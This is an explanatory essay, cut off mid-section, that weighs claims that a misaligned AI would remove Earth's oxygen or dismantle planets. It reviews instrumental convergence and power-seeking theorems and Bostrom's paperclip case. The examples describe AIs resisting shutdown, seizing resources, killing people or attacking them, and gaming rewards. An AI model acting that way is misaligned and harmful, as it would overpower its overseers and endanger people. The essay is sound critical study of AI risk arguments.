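# Could an AI remove the Earth's oxygen or take the solar system apart as a means to its goals?

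## The claim and how to judge it

Some writers on AI risk think that a very capable AI with almost any ambitious goal would remake the Earth, and eventually the solar system, to help it reach that goal. People would die in the process, even though the goal had nothing to do with them. These writers often give two examples. In one, the AI removes the oxygen from the air so that its machines do not corrode. In the other, it dismantles planets and uses the material to build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch much of its light.

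The idea that an AI could remove the Earth's oxygen or take the solar system apart as a means to its goals combines separate claims about what an AI would pursue, what physics allows and what resources the work would take. These claims are better judged separately, because someone could agree with most of them and still reject the conclusion.

### Goals, means and misalignment

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with a final goal, as someone who loves mountains may want a train ticket to reach them. "Want" need not imply feelings. In *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, Émile Torres (2022) applies the word to AI in the same sense that a spellchecker "wants" to correct misspelled words, and that sense is enough here.

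Agents with very different final goals could share some instrumental goals. Money is useful to both a mountaineer and a stamp collector, and energy, materials, computing power and continued operation would be similarly useful to an AI. Philosophers call this thesis instrumental convergence, and the claim about oxygen and planets depends heavily on it. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) applies it to a superintelligence "with almost any open-ended goal", which he expects to preserve itself and amass resources. Whether the formal case for acquiring resources supports a claim that broad is a separate question.

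A superintelligence is an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. This definition covers only thinking, and moving an atmosphere or a planet would also take a great many factories, rockets and power stations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI could lead to catastrophe, accordingly lists autonomy and external access alongside capability among the factors that determine how bad an outcome could get.

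An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from what its makers, or people at large, would want, even if it has no malice. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio counts a superintelligent, autonomous AI as potentially rogue if its goals do not include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. He acknowledges that this omission may lead to harm but will not necessarily do so.

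### Means, by-product or attack

The stock examples run together three quite different things.

An AI that removes oxygen to stop corrosion makes the change as a means, because air without oxygen is useful to it. If an AI's factories give off so much waste heat that the oceans warm, the warming is a side effect, a change that the AI's actions cause but that is neither its goal nor a means to it. (Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate away.) Warm oceans don't help the AI and may even get in its way. An AI that releases a virus because people are in its way is attacking them, since it needs them to die.

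We can tell the cases apart by imagining one link removed and asking whether the AI would still have a reason to act. If it had an alloy that never corrodes, it would have no further reason to remove the oxygen. If the same factories could run without heating the oceans, the AI would lose nothing. If there were no people on the planet, it would have no reason to release the virus, but it would still remove the oxygen and run the factories.

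The oxygen case is confusing because removing the oxygen is a means, while the deaths that follow are a side effect. Tegmark offers oxygen removal with a "perhaps" and thinks it much more likely that people go extinct as a "banal side effect" that they cannot predict. He compares this to the West African black rhino, which, he writes, people wiped out because they had other plans for its habitat and its horns. That comparison is also mixed, because habitat loss kills rhinos as a side effect, but poachers kill them to get the horns.

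Torres moves between the types within a few paragraphs. In one example, an AI with the goal of world peace launches every nuclear weapon to kill people, because without people there can be no war. In another, an AI with the goal of curing cancer uses the entire planet as raw material for research laboratories, and the deaths are incidental. Bengio has a similar pair. An AI asked to fix climate change designs a virus because people are the main obstacle, and another AI turns most of the planet into computers.

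The distinction between these types matters because evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the others. A good argument that an AI would fight people for control gives little reason to think it would find removing the oxygen worth the trouble. Likewise, showing that removing the oxygen is a poor way to prevent rust doesn't rule out an AI attacking people or overheating the planet.

### Where the examples come from

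The examples in which an AI uses the planet as raw material have a fairly clear origin. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report an suggestion by Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Minsky suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might end up taking over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The example is meant to show that even a harmless goal could lead an AI to do this.

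In the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that exists to manufacture paperclips. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), it converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips. Bostrom does not expect this to happen; the paperclips stand in for any goal that leaves out what people value. The AI would prefer a world without people for two reasons. People might switch it off, and their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. The first is a reason to attack people, whereas the second makes them one more source of raw material.

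Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, summarized the second motive in a much-repeated line from a 2008 book chapter. He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are made of atoms it can use for something else. Human bodies make up a tiny share of the Earth's matter, so their atoms alone would be a poor motive. The line makes more sense when applied to the land, water and air that people depend on. Bengio's AI, which uses most of the planet "as a giant computing infrastructure" to pursue a goal that people gave it, is roughly Minsky's machine with an unspecified goal.

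Older texts combine the same elements differently. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, Hugo de Garis (1990) imagined self-modifying machines that face a shortage of materials and decide to reduce the "ecological load" by removing human beings, who consume more than any other inferior species. The machines' motive is resources, but they still set out to get rid of people. A prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec, recorded by Elon University, is closer to the present examples. In it, a company goes out of business and leaves its robotic research division unsupervised in space. The robots become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", plunder the local materials and convert them into machines.

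The oxygen example is harder to trace and seems to have no standard source. One attributable version is a single sentence in Tegmark's April 2023 article, in which the AI removes the oxygen from the atmosphere "to reduce metallic corrosion". Tegmark gives no reference or calculation for it. Related discussion may well be older. Commenters under Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an AI-risk organisation with an update from September 2012, discuss an AI that takes every oxygen atom out of the Earth's gravity well, though the comments may be later than the post. This would be much harder than removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, because most of the planet's oxygen is in rock and water. Stuart Russell gives a similar example, in which a machine repairs the oceans and uses up oxygen in the process, but there the loss of oxygen is a side effect and has nothing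 to do with rust.

The example could still be right without a source, but there is no canonical argument to check, so anyone who wants to test it has to build the argument first.

### Six conditions

For any of these examples to come true, all of the following have to hold:

1. *The goal rewards having more resources.* Minsky's machine does better with more computers. A program that has to add up one column of figures gains nothing from a second planet.
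2. *The wish for resources does not run out early.* A goal might reward extra resources only up to a point that a single data centre already reaches.
3. *The goal does not protect the environment.* Protection could take several forms, such as a value placed on living things, a penalty for large changes or deference to people who object.
4. *The act is physically possible*, with the energy and the time that the AI has.
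5. *It beats cheaper means.* An AI with a corrosion problem could also paint its machines.
6. *Sparing the Earth is not worth its price to the AI.* Even an AI that cares very little about people might leave them a habitable planet if that cost it next to nothing.

The list assumes that somebody has built an AI with goals of its own and the power to act on them at this scale, and that nobody stops it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that anyone who argues that humans would go extinct must also explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail among people scattered over the globe in very different circumstances. That is easy to explain if the planet has no breathable air, but harder if its oceans are only somewhat warmer.

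The conditions about the AI's goal apply to oxygen, heat and planets alike, but those about physics and the resources required have to be checked separately for each kind of change. The condition about easier means is hard to meet for anything an AI would do as a means, because an AI that wants to stop rust has no reason to remove the oxygen once it knows a better way. A by-product doesn't face the same test, because the AI didn't choose it for its merits. The relevant comparison is between the factories that cause the by-product and other ways of doing their work, so much depends on the resources needed to run the factories without ruining the planet.

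A commenter under the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing people would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, which is almost no motive. But the commenter also thinks that an AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people incidentally. These are one person's rough guesses, but they illustrate how an AI might kill people as a side effect even if it had little reason to kill them deliberately.

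### Why the whole can be less likely than its parts

Suppose someone finds each of the six conditions 80 percent likely. The figure is invented for illustration and estimates nothing. Suppose also that the conditions are independent, so that learning that one of them holds says nothing about the others. The chance that all six hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

So a reader who agrees with every step, and gives each an 80% chance of being true, should still give the conclusion only slightly more than a 25% chance. This is easy to miss when considering the steps one at a time, since each sounds reasonable.

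However, independence is a strong assumption. Imagine instead that some shared background fact makes the conditions tend to stand or fall together. With a probability of 75 percent the world is such that each condition has a 95 percent chance of holding, and with a probability of 25 percent it is such that each has only a 35 percent chance. Taken singly, every condition is still exactly as likely as before, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. But the chance that all six hold is now

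0.75 × 0.95⁶ + 0.25 × 0.35⁶ ≈ 0.55.

The overall probability has doubled, although the probability of each condition on its own is unchanged. If the six conditions always held or failed together, the overall probability would be 80 percent.

Some of the real conditions are probably linked in this way. A training method that produces a goal with no upper limit may well be careless, and a careless method is also less likely to produce a goal that protects the environment. Other links run the opposite way. An AI with more advanced technology is more likely to be able to strip the atmosphere of oxygen, but also more likely to know a better way to keep metal from rusting. So in the oxygen example, an AI that can remove the oxygen is less likely to lack an easier method, which pushes the chance that all the conditions hold below the product of their separate probabilities.

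The remedy is to ask of each condition how likely it is *given that* the earlier ones hold. For two conditions A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and each further condition adds a factor of the same kind. Multiplication in this form is always valid. The usual error is to estimate each condition in isolation and then multiply as if the links did not exist.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against another misuse, which is to multiply capability, autonomy, access and other factors together to cover every kind of AI catastrophe at once. Different routes work through different mechanisms, and blocking one route lowers only the risk from that route. A low figure for the oxygen example therefore applies only to that example. Even if corrosion turns out to be a bad reason to remove the air's oxygen, the risk from the heat of an AI's factories remains.

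Torres argues that even a low probability yields a "sky-high risk", because risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, and the consequences here include the end of all life on Earth. That is a fair point about how much attention the subject deserves, but it doesn't raise the probability or replace an estimate of it. A large enough loss can make almost any scenario look urgent, even one that plainly fails one of the six conditions.

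## Does the goal reward having more resources?

The claim about oxygen and planets holds only if most ambitious goals are like the goal of Minsky's machine, which benefits from every extra computer. Writers on AI risk first argued informally that most are, and others later proved theorems about simplified agents.

### The informal argument

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). His example is a robot that plays chess. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a paper on how an AI might treat human oversight, quotes his warning that such a robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". Nobody has to program this in. The part about resources follows in a few steps:

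1. The robot's only goal is to win at chess.
2. More computing power lets it look further ahead, so it wins more often.
3. Computing power takes hardware and energy, which other people own or need.
4. The goal places no value on those people, so it gives the robot no reason to leave their hardware and energy alone.

Omohundro called the resulting behaviours drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition allows that a designer who foresees these tendencies could counteract them.

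Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, he points out, but most file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals. His own version of the argument starts from his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, we can't count on a clever AI to have humane goals. Instrumental convergence may still let us predict some of what it does, and Bostrom lists acquiring resources among the shared instrumental goals.

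Bostrom considers an obvious objection. People pile up wealth far beyond their needs partly for status, and an AI with nobody to impress might stop once it had enough computers to run its own mind. He answers that an AI with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computation, backup systems and defences, and that such projects could use up more than one planet. Acquisition would also become very cheap. Once the AI can build a spacecraft that copies itself, it pays for one successful launch and the copies do the rest, so even a small benefit would justify the expense. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers that work out how best to run the planet. (Whether such benefits ever run out is a matter for the next check.)

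Bostrom also limits the argument in ways that people who repeat it tend to leave out. Expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources. If an agent has equally powerful rivals, they may already have taken everything within reach. Even where the argument works, Bostrom thinks it lets us predict only that an AI would pursue things like resources, not the specific actions it would take to get them. The argument is therefore far from enough to predict that an AI will remove the Earth's oxygen.

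Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a more concrete situation in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A new superintelligence is on Earth, among people who could switch it off or build a rival. It has a huge number of strange preferences, some of them open-ended, meaning that more resources always satisfy them better. A rival would force it to share resources or might destroy it. The AI faces a deadline it doesn't control, because people could build that rival at any time.

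From this, Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the AI would prefer *reliable* plans, because a higher chance of success serves any goal better. It would also prefer *fast* plans, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a hundred years. And it would prefer *direct control*, meaning plans in which other agents make few or no decisions that matter. They therefore expect the AI to build its own factories and power supplies, perhaps on the floor of shallow seas, and to take away people's ability to interfere with them. It would then probably acquire many more resources.

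The preference for speed makes by-products more likely, because an AI in a hurry has less time for a cleaner method. But speed and reliability can also be reasons to acquire less. A huge engineering project takes time and can fail at many points, so the AI might choose a smaller one. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that it would want the whole universe comes from the open-ended preferences they assumed at the start.

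### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, both find an unstated inference in Bostrom's thesis, from "resources would help with the goal" to "the agent is likely to pursue resources". Gallow replies that being a billionaire might help him too, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk.

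Gallow objects to the claim that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence very little. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, Gallow argues, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the AI's desires. This seems only half right, because better technology reduces the energy and time a project needs, whatever the goal. But whether the remaining delay matters depends on the goal, and in the milk example it matters a lot.

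A modest mathematical result shows what one can safely say. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an AI now, and Π₂ the set open to it after it gains some resource. Suppose that Π₂ contains every plan in Π₁, and that each old plan is worth exactly as much as before. Then

best value in Π₂ ≥ best value in Π₁.

Gaining a new plan can't lower the value of the AI's best plan, because the AI can always go back to its old best one. If its old plans were worth 4 and 7 and the new one is worth 5, the best is still worth 7. If the new one is worth 9, the best value rises to 9.

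Sienicki and Sienicki state this result with its conditions, but acquiring resources in practice violates them. Acquisition delays the old plans and uses energy they may have needed. It may also change the environment or provoke other agents. For example, people may notice the extra power stations and try to shut the AI down. The old plan worth 7 might now be worth 6, and if the new plan is worth only 5, the AI has lost by acquiring. Even without such losses, the best value may stay the same. Gallow remarks that free birthday candles can't hurt an agent either, but nobody concludes that superintelligent AIs will carry them around.

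### The power-seeking theorem

Showing that more resources usually help an agent, and not just that they can't hurt, requires saying something about the range of possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this for Markov decision processes, a standard model of decision-making. The model has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it between states with fixed probabilities. A reward function represents the goal by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as the environment allows.

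Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. γ is a number between 0 and 1, and later rewards count more the closer it is to 1. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, and E is the average over reward functions.

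A small case shows why options matter. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches state A and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and then stay there. The agent is patient enough that only its final state counts. Now draw the rewards of A, B, C and D independently from the same continuous distribution. Each has the same chance of being the highest, so

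P(left is best) = 1/4 and P(right is best) = 3/4.

The right-hand states have an advantage over A only because there are more of them. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 1/2 at A, while the best of the other three averages 3/4, so the junction also has more power.

The theorem doesn't need a random draw. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and the highest reward falls on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the long-run outcomes that one action leaves open include a copy of those that another leaves open, with the same structure but different states. Then, under some further conditions, for every reward function at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more outcomes as favour the other. This is what they mean by saying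 that "most" reward functions favour it.

Many models represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so optimal agents in them tend to avoid it. The original result guarantees that they avoid it under at least half of the rearrangements. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised that to at least three quarters in a toy world where, as at the fork, the choice is between one dead end and three other resting places. The proportion can get much higher. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

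### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues note that real tasks are often only partly observable and trained systems are rarely optimal, and they state that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality and finds the same tendency in a wide range of retargetable decision procedures, roughly those that can be pointed at a different outcome by changing some setting. Turner also predicts there that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, though this forecast goes well beyond the theorems.

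The three-to-one advantage also depends on the agent caring about later rewards. An agent that cares only about its next step compares A with the junction, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the advantage disappears.

A bigger problem is that the theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but developers don't choose rewards at random. A company that wants its AI to accept shutdown will try to put a high reward on A. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives to seek power. So the three-quarters is a share of the possible goals, and the goals of the AIs that people build might be very untypical of them.

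The action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. With random rewards, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

The effect of costs is easy to see if we return to the fork and charge a toll *c* for going right. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that going right is still best works out as

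3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

| Toll for going right | Chance that right is still best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

So a penalty of a quarter of the full range of rewards wipes out the advantage of having three times as many end states. Each extra option also adds less than the one before. The best of *n* such rewards averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.99 for 99 end states and 0.999 for 999. An agent that already has 99 would on average gain only 0.009 from another 900, so a penalty of 0.01 would outweigh the gain. These numbers depend on rewards having a maximum. A goal of making as many paperclips as possible has no maximum, so extra matter would remain useful.

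Finally, the theorem is about options, and applying it to resources takes a further argument. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. To apply the theorem to the atmosphere, we would have to show that removing the oxygen opens up more possible futures than it closes off, and it might not. They also discuss a robot that crosses a room with a vase in it, and conclude that optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Removing the oxygen would close off many more options than breaking a vase, so an AI that wanted to keep its options open would have some reason to leave the air alone until it was sure it had no use for it.

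### Gallow's objection and the replies

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He gives each possible world a number for how much she likes it, and draws the numbers at random. Each number's distribution is symmetric around the same average. The numbers are also independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes another.

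In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then just as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if the first is "seize the Earth's resources" and the second is "do nothing". But Gallow finds that random desires make some choices more likely than others. Sia is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, at least in many simple decisions. She leans towards acts with predictable results, because the value of an unpredictable act is an average over many possible outcomes, so it is seldom the highest. She also leans towards choices that leave her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving her own mind or staying alive.

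Gallow's example of keeping choices open is close to the fork. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one. With four prizes and random desires, the first is her favourite only a quarter of the time, so she waits three times in four. Gallow and Turner therefore agree on the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether having more choices later amounts to power in the ordinary sense. Gallow offers a counterexample in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so, other things being equal, the bias pushes her towards pulling the trigger.

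He also warns against confusing *more likely* with *likely*. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

One weakness in the objection is that some first steps can be more likely than others even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. Suppose a thousand plans are equally likely to be her favourite, and 900 of them begin with getting more energy. She will then probably start by getting more energy. Gallow's daily prizes work in the same way. But the argument works only if most plans worth having begin with acquiring resources. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow also raises a complication in reply to a comment on a draft. If an early step leads to many later plans, their number counts in its favour but their unpredictability counts against it, and he says he has no idea which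 effect would be stronger.

The assumption of independence is also hard to believe. It implies that two worlds that differ by one grain of sand have unrelated values. Actual goals presumably treat similar worlds alike, so someone who likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. Many such patterns would make resources generally useful. Others, such as a preference for leaving things as they are, would make them less useful. Gallow asks critics who reject his distribution to say which one he should use instead. That is a fair question, and anyone who relies on Turner's count of rearrangements should answer it too.

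Clark tries to argue without relying on a distribution over goals. If a goal takes time to reach, an early shutdown sets it back, and this follows from the goal itself, however common such goals are. The same reasoning applies to resources when the goal is to produce as much as possible of something physical, since more matter allows more to be produced. This is probably the best way to defend the stock examples, though it leaves open how many AIs would have such a goal. Clark concedes that the argument shows an incentive but not its strength, so it doesn't predict what an AI will do.

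For many long-term goals, an AI would have some reason to acquire resources, but nobody has shown how strong that reason would be. The claim about oxygen and planets would fail if training mostly produced goals like fetching the milk, which has a definite end and is better done soon. It would also fail if acquiring resources on that scale set back the AI's goals more than the extra resources helped. We can't work out how likely either of these is from theorems about random goals.

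## Is there a point at which the AI has enough?

An AI could have a good reason to acquire resources and still stop at one data centre. The usual examples require an AI that already has as many resources as a large country and still thinks it worthwhile to go after the atmosphere or the planets. Whether an AI would keep going depends on how much it would value more resources, and for many goals that value falls quickly as it acquires more.

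### From some power to far too much

Gallow's example of the billionaire showed that people don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that they seldom pursue even the useful things they do want whatever they must give up to get them. A wide range of intelligent agents might well pursue power to some degree. Thorstad uses the term *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* for the much stronger claim that they would pursue it so far that their success would permanently deprive humanity of control over its future.

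Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

Showing that an AI is misaligned therefore isn't enough. An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment serious enough to matter. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI cares far too little about some ways people could lose control. In "rapid swamping", it cares so much about some other goal that, in its view, an achievable amount of success outweighs the harm to people.

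Thorstad considers whether training could produce an AI like that by looking at some well-known training failures. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but thinks they fall far short of the misalignment needed, and many involve very simple systems. A language model is trained on enough text to avoid interpreting "cure cancer as quickly as possible" as an instruction to give everyone tumours in order to test drugs. When he proposed that plan to GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

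This is weak evidence because it shows only that the model can give the right answer to a hypothetical question. An AI could know what people want and still have a different goal. Thorstad argues more convincingly that a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a strong argument, and that the existing arguments aren't strong enough.

In one reply to Turner's power-seeking theorem, Thorstad replaces its single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this gives developers an easy way to make their AIs harmless or, more plausibly, a clever agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, and we can't predict much about what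 it will do from the number of states. The same could be true of resources. A second planet makes a huge number of new outcomes possible, but an AI gains almost nothing from them if it cares about hardly any of the differences between them.

Still, the bank example works only because Thorstad has several values that can restrain each other. An AI with a single goal would have no other values to restrain it, and Thorstad argues only that nobody has shown such an AI to be likely. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also not enough to show that an AI would remove the oxygen or take planets apart, because an AI could permanently take control from people and have no use for most of the planet.

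Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in a set of replies to critics, respond to a similar objection from Rory Svarc, who compared AIs to states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors. They are sympathetic, but point out that peace between states relies on deterrence, which requires opponents of roughly comparable strength. They also suggest that AIs may live in hostile conditions, with people constantly replacing them and frustrating most of their goals, and that a desire for power or survival would then be more likely to end in catastrophe. These arguments help explain why an AI might fight people and win, but not why it would have a use for the atmosphere afterwards.

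### How much the next planet is worth

The simplest goals to analyse are those where the value achieved rises in proportion to resources, like making as many paperclips as possible. If each tonne of matter yields the same number of paperclips, the last tonne is worth as much as the first, so an AI that already had the Earth would value Mars no less. It would even stake everything it had on a bet with a slightly better than even chance of doubling its resources. The standard examples fit this kind of goal best.

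A satiable goal is one that the AI can fully meet with limited resources, after which more resources are worth nothing to it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) presents an economic model of the paperclip story. In the model, an AI that is stronger than every human takes all the resources there are unless its utility peaks before it has them all, in which case people keep some.

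However, an AI may seem to have enough resources only because it lacks the technology to use more, and that limit may not last. Gans notes that a factory can currently make paperclips only from certain metals, so most other matter is useless to it. An AI could do research to make more kinds of matter usable. In the model, it keeps investing in research until one more unit spent yields only one more unit of usable resources.

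Discounting also limits the AI, because later results count for less. Suppose each year of delay reduces the value of a result by 10 percent. A result a century away then counts for 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027 of its full value, so a project that takes that long has to return about 38,000 times what the AI puts in. With a discount of 1 percent a year, it only has to return about 2.7 times what the AI puts in.

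However, whether an impatient AI keeps building depends on how fast its machines can multiply. If they double every year, a year of reinvestment multiplies the discounted value by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the AI does better to keep building. If they grow by 5 percent a year, the factor is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, so the AI does better to use what it has now. An AI that hardly cares about the next century also has little reason to avoid damage that appears only then, such as slowly warming oceans.

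How much more an AI would seek also depends on how satisfied it already expects to be. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models agents that choose between sets of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The agents' goals are random, except that every agent prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney proves that if a new position lets an agent shift the probabilities in every direction from any lottery it could achieve before, the agent is practically certain to prefer that position and may take a small risk to get it. More money, energy or computing power might make such shifts possible, though he acknowledges that treating them this way involves quite a bit of idealization.

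Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then which option an agent prefers can depend on its goal. A small version of one of Tarsney's proofs has four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please and likes three of the four outcomes is certain to get one of them with the first kind of power, but has only a 5/6 chance with the second. An agent that likes a single outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first kind and a 1/2 chance with the second. The two agents therefore want different kinds of power, and we can't say which kind an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

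Tarsney thinks it is easier to predict what an AI will do if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. Suppose full success is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and not trying is worth *u*. The AI should try only if its chance of success is greater than *u*. A 60 percent chance is enough if *u* is 0.5, but a 98 percent chance is too low if *u* is 0.99.

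This is a better argument for a takeover than for taking planets apart. An AI that can dismantle Mercury presumably already has close to absolute power over the Earth. What it does next depends on whether more matter would still help it achieve its goal.

### A million paperclips and endless checking

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that asking the paperclip AI for a fixed number of paperclips may not make it safe. Suppose the target is one million and the AI has made them. A reasonable AI never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, since it may have miscounted or its memory may be wrong, so continuing to count has a higher expected value than stopping. More computers would make the count more reliable, and the AI could end up converting the planet into equipment for checking its work. Bostrom makes exceptions for an AI with a motivation system "of a special kind", or one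 whose final goal penalizes plans with an excessive impact on the world.

The argument is valid if checking costs nothing. To see what happens when it has a cost, let the probability of success be

P = 1 − exp(−R/R₀),

where R is the amount of resources the AI devotes to success, and R₀ is the amount that cuts the remaining chance of failure to 37 percent of what it was. At R = 10 R₀, the remaining chance of failure is exp(−10) ≈ 0.0045 percent, or about 1 in 22,000. All the other matter in the universe could improve the AI's chances by no more than that. If seizing it brought even a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing the paperclips, the AI would do better to stop.

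Under the same formula, if each further R₀ lowers the chance of success by *c*, perhaps because people might notice and interfere, the AI should stop when exp(−R/R₀) has fallen to *c*. But the exponential form is an assumption, and the AI's doubts might shrink more slowly, so the table includes a case where the remaining chance of failure is 1/(1 + R/R₀).

| Loss of success from each further R₀ | Stopping point, exponential case | Stopping point, slower case |
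|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 R₀ | 31 R₀ |
| 1 in a million | 14 R₀ | 999 R₀ |
| 1 in a billion | 21 R₀ | about 32,000 R₀ |

In the exponential case, making acquisition a thousand times safer increases the amount the AI wants by only 7 R₀. If R₀ is a small workshop, the AI would stop at 21 workshops even with a risk of one in a billion. In the slower case it would want about 32,000 workshops, which is a lot of industry but much smaller than a planet. Counting paperclips presumably doesn't need a large R₀, but a harder task could need an enormous one, and the conclusion would change.

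The goal could also be harder to satisfy than it sounds. If the AI wants the million paperclips to exist *forever*, it has a continuing reason to build defences, because new dangers will keep arising. If the goal has a deadline, such as a million paperclips existing at noon today, the AI has no reason to keep counting tomorrow, because checking is useful only while it can still correct a mistake. Gallow's quart of milk is less safe than it looks, because "as soon as possible" gives the AI a reason to hurry, but it might still want to verify the delivery afterwards.

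Others have looked for ways to weaken the demand for certainty. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, suggests risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. A commenter there objects that people don't optimize at all but "satisfice", Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough and moving on to the next problem. Another commenter answers that human minds are messy products of evolution, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could just give it a single utility function. This reply fits today's AI poorly, since developers train language models on human text and don't write their goals line by line.

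Satisficing is also not a complete solution. An AI that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success doesn't need to take over the planet, but the rule doesn't stop it from choosing a plan that involves doing so. Whether it avoids such drastic plans depends on what else it values.

### An AI that doesn't trust its helpers

Gans argues that an AI like Bostrom's paperclip maker might also refuse to become powerful, however many paperclips it is meant to make, because the means of gaining power would threaten its goal.

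His model is a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker and nobody has to trade. The AI starts out with no power and has to use resources to gain it. If each increase in power always brings in more resources than it took to gain, the AI eventually becomes the strongest agent and takes everything, as in the usual story.

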